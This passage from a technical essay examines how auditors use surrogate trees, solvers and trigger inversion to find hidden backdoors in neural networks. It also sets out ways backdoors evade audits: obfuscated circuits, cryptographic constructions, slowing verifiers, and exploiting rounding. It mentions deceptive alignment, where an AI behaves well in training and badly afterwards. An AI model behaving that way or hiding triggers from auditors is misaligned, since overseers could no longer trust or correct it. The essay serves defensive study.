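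To test this, they trained a neural network on packets with the internet addresses hidden, and it was right in 93.6% of cases. When they also hid the port numbers and the numbers that keep packets in order, the same network's accuracy fell to 50.2%. A simpler model given only the ports and the sequence number reached 93.3%. But a new network trained without any of these fields still reached 91.1%.

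These results confirm that the first network relied heavily on the hidden fields, though some of the drop may have come from testing it on packets unlike those it was trained on. The recovery is harder to interpret, because the new network may have learned something real about the applications or found further shortcuts. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), which presents a method for detecting such shortcuts, gives another example in which timestamps in packet headers can identify mobile apps in a particular dataset, but not when the timestamps are randomized or disabled.

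In the closest recent counterpart to the Trustee audits, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to audit models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They trained eight models themselves, including two neural networks, and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. The language model could only submit data for invented patients and read the predictions. It had to write a surrogate formula and list any problems.

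Its surrogates reproduced the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a formula that an analyst would typically fit. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's formula. The language model found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. All three misses were on the model with the smallest planted reversal, a flaw that makes a known risk factor appear protective. A program Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

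However, the flaws were not rare. In one kind, the model underestimated the risk for 6% to 13% of patients, by enough to turn a correct prediction of 50% into 27%. The instructions also told the language model which three kinds of problem to look for. Liu and Yang point out that their study does not show what the language model would find without being told what kind of flaw to expect.

False alarms were a bigger problem. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but tiny steps in the models' predictions, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The language model listed more problems per run for the clean models (17) than for the flawed ones (10). A search for triggers that is sensitive enough to detect very small effects will also detect many harmless ones.

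The surrogate formulas also could not exactly express a flaw that depended on three conditions, because they could include products of two inputs but not three. The language model had to report such flaws in its separate list. An auditor who received only the formula, with its R² of 0.976, would not have had that list.

### Faithful to the model or to the facts

The Trustee audits used trees to criticize models. People also read surrogates to learn about the world, for example which habits raise medical costs, but fidelity to the model is a poor guide for that purpose. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, described earlier, the linear surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the true costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

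The surrogate scored lower than the linear model fitted to the costs, which suggests that it copied systematic errors from the network, although chance differences between samples may have contributed. If the network had learned the correct average cost for every kind of customer, the two linear models would be the same with enough data, because the best linear approximation to the averages is also the best linear approximation to the costs. A faithful surrogate should copy the network's errors if the aim is to describe the network, but this misleads anyone who takes the formula as a description of medical costs.

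Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices shows that equal fidelity can go with opposite results:

| Homes | Fidelity (R²) | Network's typical error | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Highest-income tenth | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network about equally well in both groups. It was much less accurate than the network in the middle group, which the network was trained on, but more accurate among the highest-income homes, which were not in its training data. The short Heartbleed tree would likewise have been more accurate than its network on the 1,000 new attacks. The fidelity figures therefore don't show which model to trust.

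Liu and Yang found the same problem using a different method. They used a language model to extract 601 unexpected relationships from the eight clean stroke models, such as two conditions that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of these relationships held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Much of what the surrogates accurately described was noise that the models had learned.

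### Fidelity for different groups of people

Fidelity can also vary between groups of people, which matters when an auditor uses a surrogate to look for discrimination. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted small decision trees to models that predicted income, bar exam success, death in intensive care, or reoffending. They compared the trees' average fidelity with their fidelity for the worst-served group.

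The largest difference for a tree was on the bar exam task, where its fidelity to a neural network was 11.5 percentage points lower for one of five racial groups than on average. A more flexible surrogate, which adds up a separate curve for each input, did no better, with a difference of 13.5 points. For trees on the other three tasks, the difference was at most 1.5 points. Average fidelity alone therefore doesn't show whether a surrogate is much less faithful for one group.

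Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that a surrogate misstates the difference in approval rates between two groups by the difference between its average errors in those groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative. Suppose a bank's network approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, a difference of 20 points. If the surrogate wrongly refuses a tenth of all applicants in group A and wrongly approves a tenth of those in group B, it approves 50% of each. It has 90% fidelity in both groups, but the discrimination has disappeared. A surrogate with equal fidelity in both groups can therefore still hide discrimination from an auditor if its errors go in opposite directions.

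Balagopalan and colleagues trained surrogate trees on equal numbers of people from each group, but this did not reliably reduce the fidelity gaps between groups, and in one case it made them considerably larger. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so a shortage of examples cannot be the only cause.

Later research has extended these findings mainly to explanations of single decisions. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the same measures of the gap. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) tested six methods that score how much each word contributed to a language model's answer. Many of their test sentences were pairs differing only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations of significantly different quality for the two versions, even when the training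 data treated the genders equally. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes how an explanation can make a protected attribute such as race look unimportant while the model still relies on it.

Many different surrogates can match a model about equally well, so a company that supplies its own surrogate for an audit can choose one that has high fidelity but misleads the auditor.

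## Would a hidden trigger be visible in an exact tree or program?

An exact translation of a network contains any hidden trigger the network has, but an auditor still has to find it. How hard that is depends on the translation's form and length.

### The exact tree of the loan network

Call the 20 conditions in the loan network's hidden pattern p1 to p20. An exact tree that tests one input at a time, starting with x1 and x2, has 43 leaves:

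```
x1 = no:
    p1 fails                      ->  refuse     depth 2
    p1 holds, p2 fails            ->  refuse     depth 3
    ...
    p1 to p19 hold, p20 fails     ->  refuse     depth 21
    p1 to p20 all hold            ->  approve    depth 21
x1 = yes, x2 = no:
    the same 21 leaves, one level deeper         depths 3 to 22
x1 = yes, x2 = yes                ->  approve    depth 2
```

The trigger is visible here. Only five leaves are at depth 21 or 22, and two of them approve applicants whom the ordinary rule would refuse. An auditor could find them by sorting the leaves by depth, without having seen a triggered application. The pruned tree, "approve if x1 and x2", has three leaves and does not contain the trigger.

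Most exact trees are far too long to read leaf by leaf, and a network without a hidden trigger may also have rare exceptions. It therefore helps to know when a deep leaf is reliable evidence of a trigger.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano and colleagues answer this with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original function f from an agreed class, such as trees with at most 43 leaves.
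2. A random draw from D produces the trigger, x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, chooses a changed function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f at x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs from D.
4. The defender receives either f with a new random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and must say which.

The defender sees the complete function, including every branch if it is a tree. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is *defendable* if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, even one who knows the method.

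On the loan form, f might be the three-leaf tree and x* an application with x1 = no. The attacker makes a pattern from 20 of the application's other answers and adds it to the tree. The original and modified trees then disagree on about 7 applications in 10 million, so the change is valid for any ε at least that large.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could remove a rare rule instead of adding one. Suppose an honest network refuses every application that matches a 20-input pattern known from past frauds, and the attacker deletes this rule. The changed tree is again "approve if x1 and x2", and a fraudulent application that meets this condition reaches the same leaf as any ordinary approval, so the defender has no separate branch to find.

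In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an attacker who already knows the trigger x* can choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender almost always sees a function that returns 1 at one random input, together with an unrelated input where it returns 0, so no method can tell the two cases apart better than a coin flip. The attack rarely works if the trigger is drawn after f is fixed, because a random input almost never matches a rare rule already in f.

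### The leaf-depth test

For decision trees and uniform yes/no inputs, the defender can win by looking at a single number. Each test on the way to a leaf halves the share of inputs that get that far, so a random input reaches a leaf at depth d with probability 2^-d. (Depth here counts different inputs, so testing the same one twice adds nothing.)

Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth d in the original tree and one at depth d* in the changed tree. Every input that reaches both of these leaves gets the same two conflicting answers as x*. To reach both, an input has to satisfy at most d + d* conditions, so these inputs make up at least 2^-(d + d*) of the total. The attacker may change at most a share ε, which gives

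2^-(d + d*) ≤ ε, or d + d* ≥ log₂(1/ε).

At the loan trigger's rate, log₂(1/ε) is about 20.4, so the two depths must add up to at least 21. A triggered application with x1 = no reaches depth 1 in the three-leaf tree and depth 21 in the exact tree, so its depths add up to 22.

The defender sees only one of the two trees, so the proof also has to show that x* was probably at a shallow leaf in the original. If that tree has at most s leaves, all the leaves that a random input reaches with probability δ/s or less have a combined probability of at most δ. A random trigger therefore misses them with probability at least 1 − δ. If ε is below (δ/s)², the leaf in the changed tree must then be rare, with a probability below δ/s. The defender flags an input if

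2^-depth ≤ δ/s.

With 43 leaves and δ = 0.05, this flags inputs at depth 10 or more. The guarantee covers triggers that affect fewer than 1.35 inputs in a million, which includes the loan trigger. The test takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and needs no other queries.

Triggered applications are much rarer in real use than in the game, where they appear half the time. In the exact loan tree, one uniformly random application in 256 reaches depth 10 or more, usually because it matches the first seven or eight conditions of the pattern. If a bank flagged every application that deep, only about one flagged application in 5,500 would carry the trigger. The bank could raise the threshold to depth 21, where three in eight flagged applications would carry it, but only someone who had already studied the tree would know to choose that depth.

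### Pruning removes the evidence

The proof by Christiano and colleagues implies that pruning removes the deep leaves their test relies on, though they do not discuss pruning. Under uniform inputs, a leaf at depth d has support 2^-d, so the deepest leaves have the least support. If an auditor kept the ten largest branches of the exact loan tree, as Trustee's recommended settings do, no remaining leaf would be deeper than 6. In the three-leaf tree, a triggered application reaches "refuse" at depth 1 or 2 and raises no alarm. An auditor who has an exact tree should therefore keep the full version for detection, even if people read only the short one.

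### Where depth stops being informative

The guarantee weakens as trees gain leaves. With 10,000 leaves and the same δ, the test flags leaves at depth 18 or more, but the guarantee covers only triggers that affect fewer than 2.5 inputs in 100 billion. The loan trigger is far more common than that. The test would still catch it at depth 21, but an attacker with that many leaves could arrange an equally rare trigger so that neither tree has a leaf deep enough to be flagged.

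The proof also requires inputs to be uniform, or at least independent of one another. If 80% of applicants give each answer in the pattern, independently, about 0.6% of applications reach the approving leaf at depth 21, so a deep leaf is not necessarily rare. The defender can correct for this by using the leaf's actual probability in place of 2^-d. But when answers are correlated, the region shared by the two leaves can be far less probable than the proof assumes, even if each leaf is common.

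Whether depth can expose a trigger also depends on the form of the tests. The oblique tree built directly from the loan network's two hidden units has only four leaves, and one of its tests, "m > 19", checks the entire pattern at once. All four leaves are at depth 2, so the trigger's leaf can't be identified by its depth, though it could still be identified by its probability. Exact translations of ReLU networks usually produce oblique trees, and it is harder to calculate how often random inputs reach a leaf when each test combines many inputs.

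### Defenders with unlimited time

Without limits on computation, what decides the game for any class of functions is its VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable probability of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε)),

where Θ stands for a constant factor. Their proof gives a method that fails with probability at most 15 · VC · ε.

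In that method, the defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the given function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote contradicts the given function, the input is probably the trigger. Each sample is small enough to miss all the changed inputs at least four times in five, so the new function usually predicts the original function's answer.

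For the loan trigger, each round needs about 280,000 samples. There are fewer than 2^325 trees with up to 43 leaves on 30 inputs, so the VC dimension is below 325 and the method fails at most 0.35% of the time. Because query-based surrogates lose triggers, comparing their outputs with the network's can reveal triggered inputs. The surrogate "approve if x1 and x2" is useless for the leaf-depth test, but it disagrees with the network on a triggered application, so the comparison exposes that application. This works well only if the surrogate agrees with the network on nearly all other inputs, since a surrogate with 95% fidelity would raise a false alarm on one in twenty ordinary inputs.

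The general proof uses an exponential-time learning algorithm, but if a class has an efficient PAC learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead and finish in polynomial time.

Relearning is less promising if nobody planted the trigger. The Alignment Research Center's companion article, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, presents the game as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. Ordinary training would have produced such a system, so training another model could produce the same fault. The system's trigger would also depend on its own reasoning rather than on a random draw.

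Christiano and colleagues therefore put more hope in what they call mechanistic defenses, which examine how a function computes its answer. The leaf-depth test is one, because it runs the tree only on the suspicious input. The center has since worked on estimating rare outputs in a similar way. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the center conjectures that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, and at least as well.

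### Programs that conceal their triggers

A program can be short even when every exact tree for the same function is enormous. "Approve if an even number of the 30 answers are yes" takes one line of code, but its exact tree has 2^30 leaves, all at depth 30. If an attacker changes the answer for one application, a single leaf changes and the tree keeps its shape, so comparing leaf depths can't reveal the change.

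An auditor might instead run the program on the suspicious input and look for a step that receives an unusual combination of values. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample found by Thomas Read. With four inputs, it looks like this:

```
original:    x4 and x3
changed:     (((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2) or (x4 and x3)) and x3
rewritten:   (x1 and x2 and x3) or (x4 and x3)
```

The second and third lines always give the same answer. They differ from the first only when x1, x2 and x3 are true and x4 is false. The same construction works for any number of inputs n and changes the answer for exactly one of the 2^n possible inputs. In the changed version, each "and" and each "or" still receives every combination of true and false at least an eighth of the time on random inputs, so no single step looks unusual when the trigger arrives. In the rewritten version, the first bracket is true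 for only one in 2^(n−1) random inputs, which makes the trigger easy to notice. A trigger can therefore be much easier to notice in one exact program than in another for the same function.

Rewriting the program first would solve this example, but no efficient method can do so for every program. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of polynomial-size Boolean circuits is not efficiently defendable. These circuits are programs made of "and", "or" and "not" steps, and the number of steps grows only moderately with the number of inputs. An attacker can change the answer for a single input so that any polynomial-time defender does only negligibly better than guessing at detecting the change, even when given the full circuit and the trigger.

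The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* exists, which scrambles circuits so that, if two of them have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one was scrambled. Cryptographers have constructed such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but these are far too slow for practical use. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise. It thinks it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, since people still understand little of what happens inside most networks.

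An exact program therefore contains the trigger somewhere in its code, but people may not be able to find it. Finding it is easy in small trees where each test uses a single input, but in general programs it may be no easier than finding it in the network's weights.

### Inspecting a model before use

In the game, the defender judges a particular input. An auditor who inspects a model before use has no such input, and the known results for that task are more discouraging. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses the example of a bank, which hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company secretly keeps the ability to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, and can then sell this service to applicants.

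Goldwasser and colleagues' digital-signature backdoor is undetectable to auditors who can only query the model. Their second type, for models trained with Random Fourier Features, stays hidden even from auditors who have all the weights and the training data. In this training method, the first layer consists of random numbers and only the last layer learns. The company follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data, but chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. They give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one random hidden layer, based on a different hardness assumption.

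The theorem covers any efficient algorithm, including one that extracts a tree or program from the weights and then searches it for a backdoor. If the hardness assumption holds, building and inspecting the exact tree of such a ReLU network cannot expose this backdoor in polynomial time.

The theorem does not cover networks trained in the usual way, with every layer learning. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that in the Random Fourier Features construction, people without the key can efficiently find even stronger manipulations than the key provides. Their own construction works for deep networks, though the first layer must still be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Networks with and without the backdoor come from almost the same probability distribution, so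 even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. However, this is a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner find, for any input, a very different one that produces nearly the same output.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) studies how hard it is to decide whether a ReLU network has a trigger. The auditor knows which inputs the trigger would occupy and which values each can take, and must decide whether some choice of those values forces a given answer, whatever the other inputs are. For the loan network, this would mean checking up to 2^20 candidate patterns. Checking even one can be hard, because it means verifying a rule such as "if p1 to p20 hold, approve". An earlier paper by Wurm shows that verifying extracted rules is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method works for every network unless P = NP.

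Searching over all candidates is even harder. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP and co-NP in the standard ranking of problems by difficulty. If a widely believed conjecture holds, no method can always find the answer with a polynomial number of calls to a tool that certifies robustness. These are worst-case results, and many real networks may be much easier to check.

### Attackers who can only poison data

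The impossibility results assume attackers who can write the circuit or choose the random numbers used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that these results do not extend to attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. Such an attack fails if the trigger condition is too hard for training to learn from those examples. If training can learn it, a defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can run the same training and learn it too.

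Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the condition rose together. With a key designed to be hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The result is encouraging because poisoned data is a realistic way to plant a backdoor. But the defender needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights does not provide them. When the trigger is rare, the main difficulty is still finding the first example.

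## How can an audit find, or make harmless, what a surrogate leaves out?

An auditor who has a surrogate can search for a trigger by looking for any input on which the surrogate and the network disagree. A computer can recognize such an input without knowing what the trigger looks like. The auditor then adds the input to the data, rebuilds the surrogate and searches again. Trustee's inner loop works this way, but it checks only inputs it already has, so it cannot find a trigger that is absent from its data. Other methods use the network's internal states or weights to decide where to look. If the search fails, the auditor may still be able to make a trigger harmless by running the surrogate, which lacks it, in place of the network.

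### A loop for recurrent networks

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) built such a loop in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. Their networks read a string one character at a time and update a list of numbers, the network's state, after each character. The surrogate is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states, each marked "accept" or "reject", and moves from one state to the next with each character.

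An algorithm from 1987 called L* proposes the automaton. It keeps a table of string beginnings and endings and asks the network about every combination. Two beginnings lead to the same state if the network gives the same answers after both of them, whichever ending from the table follows. Once the table is complete, L* needs an equivalence query, which nobody can run directly on a network. Weiss and colleagues approximate it with a second, rougher automaton that they build from the network's own states:

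```
divide the network's possible states into regions   # at first, one region
repeat:
    follow both automata in parallel, shortest strings first
    if they conflict on a string:
        run the string through the network
        if the L* automaton is wrong: return the string as a counterexample
        otherwise: split the region that caused the conflict
    if no conflict remains: accept the L* automaton
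```

The method checks every conflict against the network, so every counterexample is real. In one test, two networks learned to recognize balanced parentheses among other letters. With 400 seconds per extraction, the extracted automata agreed with both networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. When random sampling supplied the counterexamples instead, agreement was 87% for one network and 94% for the other, and the automata handled nesting only two or three deep. The directed search also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, even though that network made no mistakes on its roughly 44,600 training strings.

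Another network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. The search returned seven counterexamples, each in less than nine seconds, while random sampling found none in 400 seconds. Three of the seven, including "5x.nem", were strings without an @ that the network accepted. The extraction failed, since the last complete automaton had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. But the counterexamples would have shown an auditor that the network was faulty, so the loop can be worth running even if it never produces a usable surrogate.

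Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree and still both be wrong about the network. This is likely to happen with a hidden trigger. Suppose the email network also accepted any string that contained a certain ten-character code. The search does not extend a string that lands in a region it has already explored. A string with half of the code will probably land in the same region as ordinary strings, so the search will not extend it to the full code. To keep the automata from agreeing too early, the method creates up to 1,024 regions in its first split. Even so, in one of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it accepted a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly.

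The 2025 method for state machines, described earlier, uses random sequences and slightly altered versions of them instead of a second automaton. For transformers, *BlockCert* (2025) extracts mechanisms from single blocks and attaches certificates that a small program can check automatically. The extraction starts from the model's activations on a chosen set of prompts, so an auditor would have to ask whether a certificate still holds for prompts outside that set.

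### Asking a solver for a disagreement

For a small network, a solver can answer a true equivalence query. An SMT solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that no such values exist. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, presented a first encoding of this kind for comparing two neural networks. The same approach works for a network and a rule. With the two-unit loan network and the surrogate "approve if x1 and x2", one possible kind of disagreement looks like this:

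```
each of x1 to x30 is 0 or 1
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 - 1)
h2 = max(0, m - 19)           m = number of pattern inputs that match
h1 + h2 - 0.5 > 0             the network approves
x1 + x2 <= 1                  the surrogate refuses
```

The last condition forces h1 to be 0. The network then approves only if h2 is above 0.5, which requires m to be above 19.5. Since m is a whole number no larger than 20, all 20 inputs must match. We can therefore find the trigger by algebra, without millions of random queries.

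The opposite disagreement, in which the surrogate approves an application that the network refuses, is impossible. The surrogate approves only when x1 and x2 are both 1. In that case h1 is 1 and h2 cannot be negative, so the score is at least 0.5 and the network approves too. An auditor can add a rule for the pattern to the surrogate and repeat both searches. Neither search has a solution this time, so the new surrogate matches the network on all 1,073,741,824 applications.

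For a tree, the auditor can use a solver to check, leaf by leaf, whether the network ever gives a different answer from the tree's on an input that reaches that leaf. A proof that it never does covers every such input, including combinations that no honest applicant would submit and that sampling from real applications would never produce. A counterexample gives the auditor the triggered input, which is otherwise hard to find. If the solver runs out of time, the auditor learns nothing about that leaf.

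Tools for larger networks usually work with bounds. In the leaf "x1 = no", m lies between 0 and 20, so h2 lies between 0 and 1 and the score between −0.5 and 0.5. Because the score might be positive, the tool splits the problem into two cases. If h2 is off, the score is −0.5 and the network refuses. If h2 is on, the network may approve, and the tool proposes an application that the network seems to approve. This technique is called *branch and bound*, and N uncertain units can produce up to 2^N cases.

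The tool must then run the proposed application through the network, because bounds are often loose and can suggest disagreements that do not exist. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such false alarms in the related task of proving that a network never gives very different outputs for two similar inputs. Its method reduces false alarms by splitting on the difference between the same node's values in the two runs. It solved more problems than methods that split on single nodes, but it is incomplete, so it cannot settle every case even with unlimited time.

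### Which networks can solvers handle?

The difficulty of the comparison depends on the kinds of models involved. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a computer can compare two decision trees in polynomial time by going through their leaves, but comparing a tree with a collection of trees is NP-hard. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete.

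They also built VeryDiff, a tool that compares a network with a pruned copy of itself. It moves through both networks layer by layer and keeps bounds on the difference between them, which are much tighter than separate bounds on each. Here two networks count as equivalent if their outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε within a given region of inputs. The table shows how many comparisons VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier, could settle with two minutes for each:

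| Networks | Tool | Equivalence proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | VeryDiff | 150 | 153 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 121 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits | VeryDiff | 352 | 62 |
| | α,β-CROWN | 175 | 110 |

On the digits, VeryDiff proved equivalence twice as often but found about half as many counterexamples. An auditor looking for triggers needs counterexamples at least as much as proofs, so running both tools would make sense. Neither advantage is certain to carry over to surrogates. VeryDiff is fast because the two networks it compares have matching layers and similar weights, but a decision tree has no layers to match.

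Teuber and colleagues also found that tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same class. They add that such a proof is typically impossible for large parts of the input space anyway, because pruning always changes some answers. They therefore propose a weaker requirement, that the second model must agree whenever the first is confident. If the first model gives class i a probability of at least δ, its scores z must satisfy

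zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other class j.

For δ = 0.9, the gap is at least ln 9, or about 2.2, which is a linear condition that solvers handle well. In tests on networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved the weaker requirement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN proved it in 18. With the audited network as the first model, such a proof would rule out any trigger that is missing from the surrogate and to which the network responds confidently. The surrogate could still lack a trigger that changes the network's answer by a narrow margin.

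The annual VNN-COMP competition gives an idea of the sizes that current tools attempt. These are some of the 2026 problems, as listed by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
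| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | whether a network gives safe advice to avoid a collision |
| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | whether a controller stays close to a linear model |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | whether small changes to one image alter its class |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | whether changes to some or all pixels of one image alter its class |

Tools may not solve every problem that organizers set, and each question about the largest networks covers only the immediate surroundings of a single image. A trigger could be anywhere in the input space, so an equivalence check would have to cover far more. Checking large regions is realistic mainly for networks with few inputs.

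LinearizeNN comes closest to checking a surrogate. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its network, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its designers approximated it with a set of linear models, one for each region of inputs. The tools have to prove, region by region, that

A·x + b + l ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + u,

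where A·x + b is the linear model and l and u are the permitted margins. The competition's old format could not relate outputs to inputs in this way, so the designers had to pass the inputs through to the network's output. A new version of the format, introduced in 2026, allows questions about several networks at once, which should make equivalence checks easier to state.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. One of its benchmarks, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them, so it tests verifiers much as planted triggers test extraction methods. Even a correct tool's proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can change answers very close to a borderline.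 An attacker might exploit this.

An attacker could also try to make verification slow. Another benchmark uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. Its designers wanted more demanding tests, but the supplier of a backdoored model could use the same technique to make an auditor's solver run out of time. Better tools will partly offset this, and AI has made them quicker to build. Two people built vibecheck, the verifier that placed second in 2026, in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code.

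### Reporting what a test could have missed

Most audits will have to rely on samples, at least for part of the input space. Their reports can make clear how much room that leaves for a trigger. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 uniformly random applications to the loan network and finds no disagreement with the three-leaf tree. "Fidelity: 100%" would be a correct summary but a misleading one. A better report would give an upper limit on disagreement for each leaf, using the 3/n rule, and add what a solver was able to settle:

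| Check | Applications tested | Disagreements | Possible disagreement (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form, random | 10,000 | 0 | up to 0.03% |
| Leaf "x1 = no" | about 5,000 | 0 | up to 0.06% |
| Leaf "x1 = yes, x2 = no" | about 2,500 | 0 | up to 0.12% |
| Leaf "x1 = yes, x2 = yes" | about 2,500 | 0 | up to 0.12% |
| Leaf "x1 = yes, x2 = yes", solver | all | 0 | none |

On this form, an allowance of 0.03% covers about 320,000 possible applications, far more than the 768 that the trigger affects. In the last row, however, the proof allows no exceptions in that leaf, so any remaining trigger must turn a refusal into an approval.

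*ReasonX* already reports a fidelity figure for each leaf of a surrogate tree. These figures reveal poor fidelity in rarely used leaves, but not the loan trigger, which affects fewer than one in a million applications in either "refuse" leaf. Because the surrogate defines the leaves, a trigger it has missed is unlikely to coincide with one of them.

Reports should therefore also include the surrogate's fidelity on inputs chosen without using the surrogate. These can be inputs that the network gets wrong, as in Lal and Mithal's nursery data, or altered inputs, as in the audit of the VPN detector. Both tests are easy to run, though the first requires true labels and the second requires someone to choose the alterations.

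*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four conditions for calling a simple rule a faithful surrogate. The rule's graded outputs must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher, its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's, and κ, which measures agreement corrected for chance, must be at least 0.8. The fourth and most demanding condition is that the rule must still match the model after the researchers disable every component the rule does not mention. This excludes a rule that gives the right answers when the model reaches them another way.

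The surrogate "approve if x1 and x2" would pass all four conditions. Its κ is above 0.99999, and disabling everything except the unit h1 makes the network identical to it. The fourth condition can confirm that the named components are enough for ordinary behavior, but ordinary behavior does not need a trigger's component. A surrogate can therefore describe one real mechanism correctly and leave out another.

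### Looking for the trigger directly

An auditor can also search for a trigger without building a surrogate. The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA that began in 2020. Its organizers gave research teams sets of clean and backdoored models, and the teams' detectors had to tell them apart. The tests began with image classifiers and later included text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and language models. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies.

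*Weight analysis* looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had other models to compare them with. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the weights is too small to stand out. Even when the analysis succeeds, the auditor may learn only that a model is suspicious. The auditor cannot correct a surrogate with that information, because there is still no triggered input to add.

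*Trigger inversion* starts from a behavior and searches for an input that causes it. Neural Cleanse, an early method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign images to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern may be a trigger. Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it takes much more computation. It is also useful for rule extraction, because an inverted trigger is the counterexample that the loop needs.

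Inversion usually follows gradients, but the two-unit loan network provides none to follow because a partly complete trigger leaves its score unchanged. In the variant whose score begins to rise at 15 matches, an auditor who can see scores would find an application with a raised score after about 48 random queries on average. Changing each of that application's 30 inputs in turn would then identify the whole pattern, typically bringing the total to fewer than a hundred queries. The two networks give the same answer on every application, so an auditor cannot tell in advance which one they are searching.

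The program also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns by itself and that an attacker could exploit like a planted trigger. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass. The header bytes in the VPN data are a similar case. Natural Trojans make it harder to decide whether a suspicious pattern is evidence of an attack, but an auditor who only wants to know how the model behaves would want to find both them and planted triggers.

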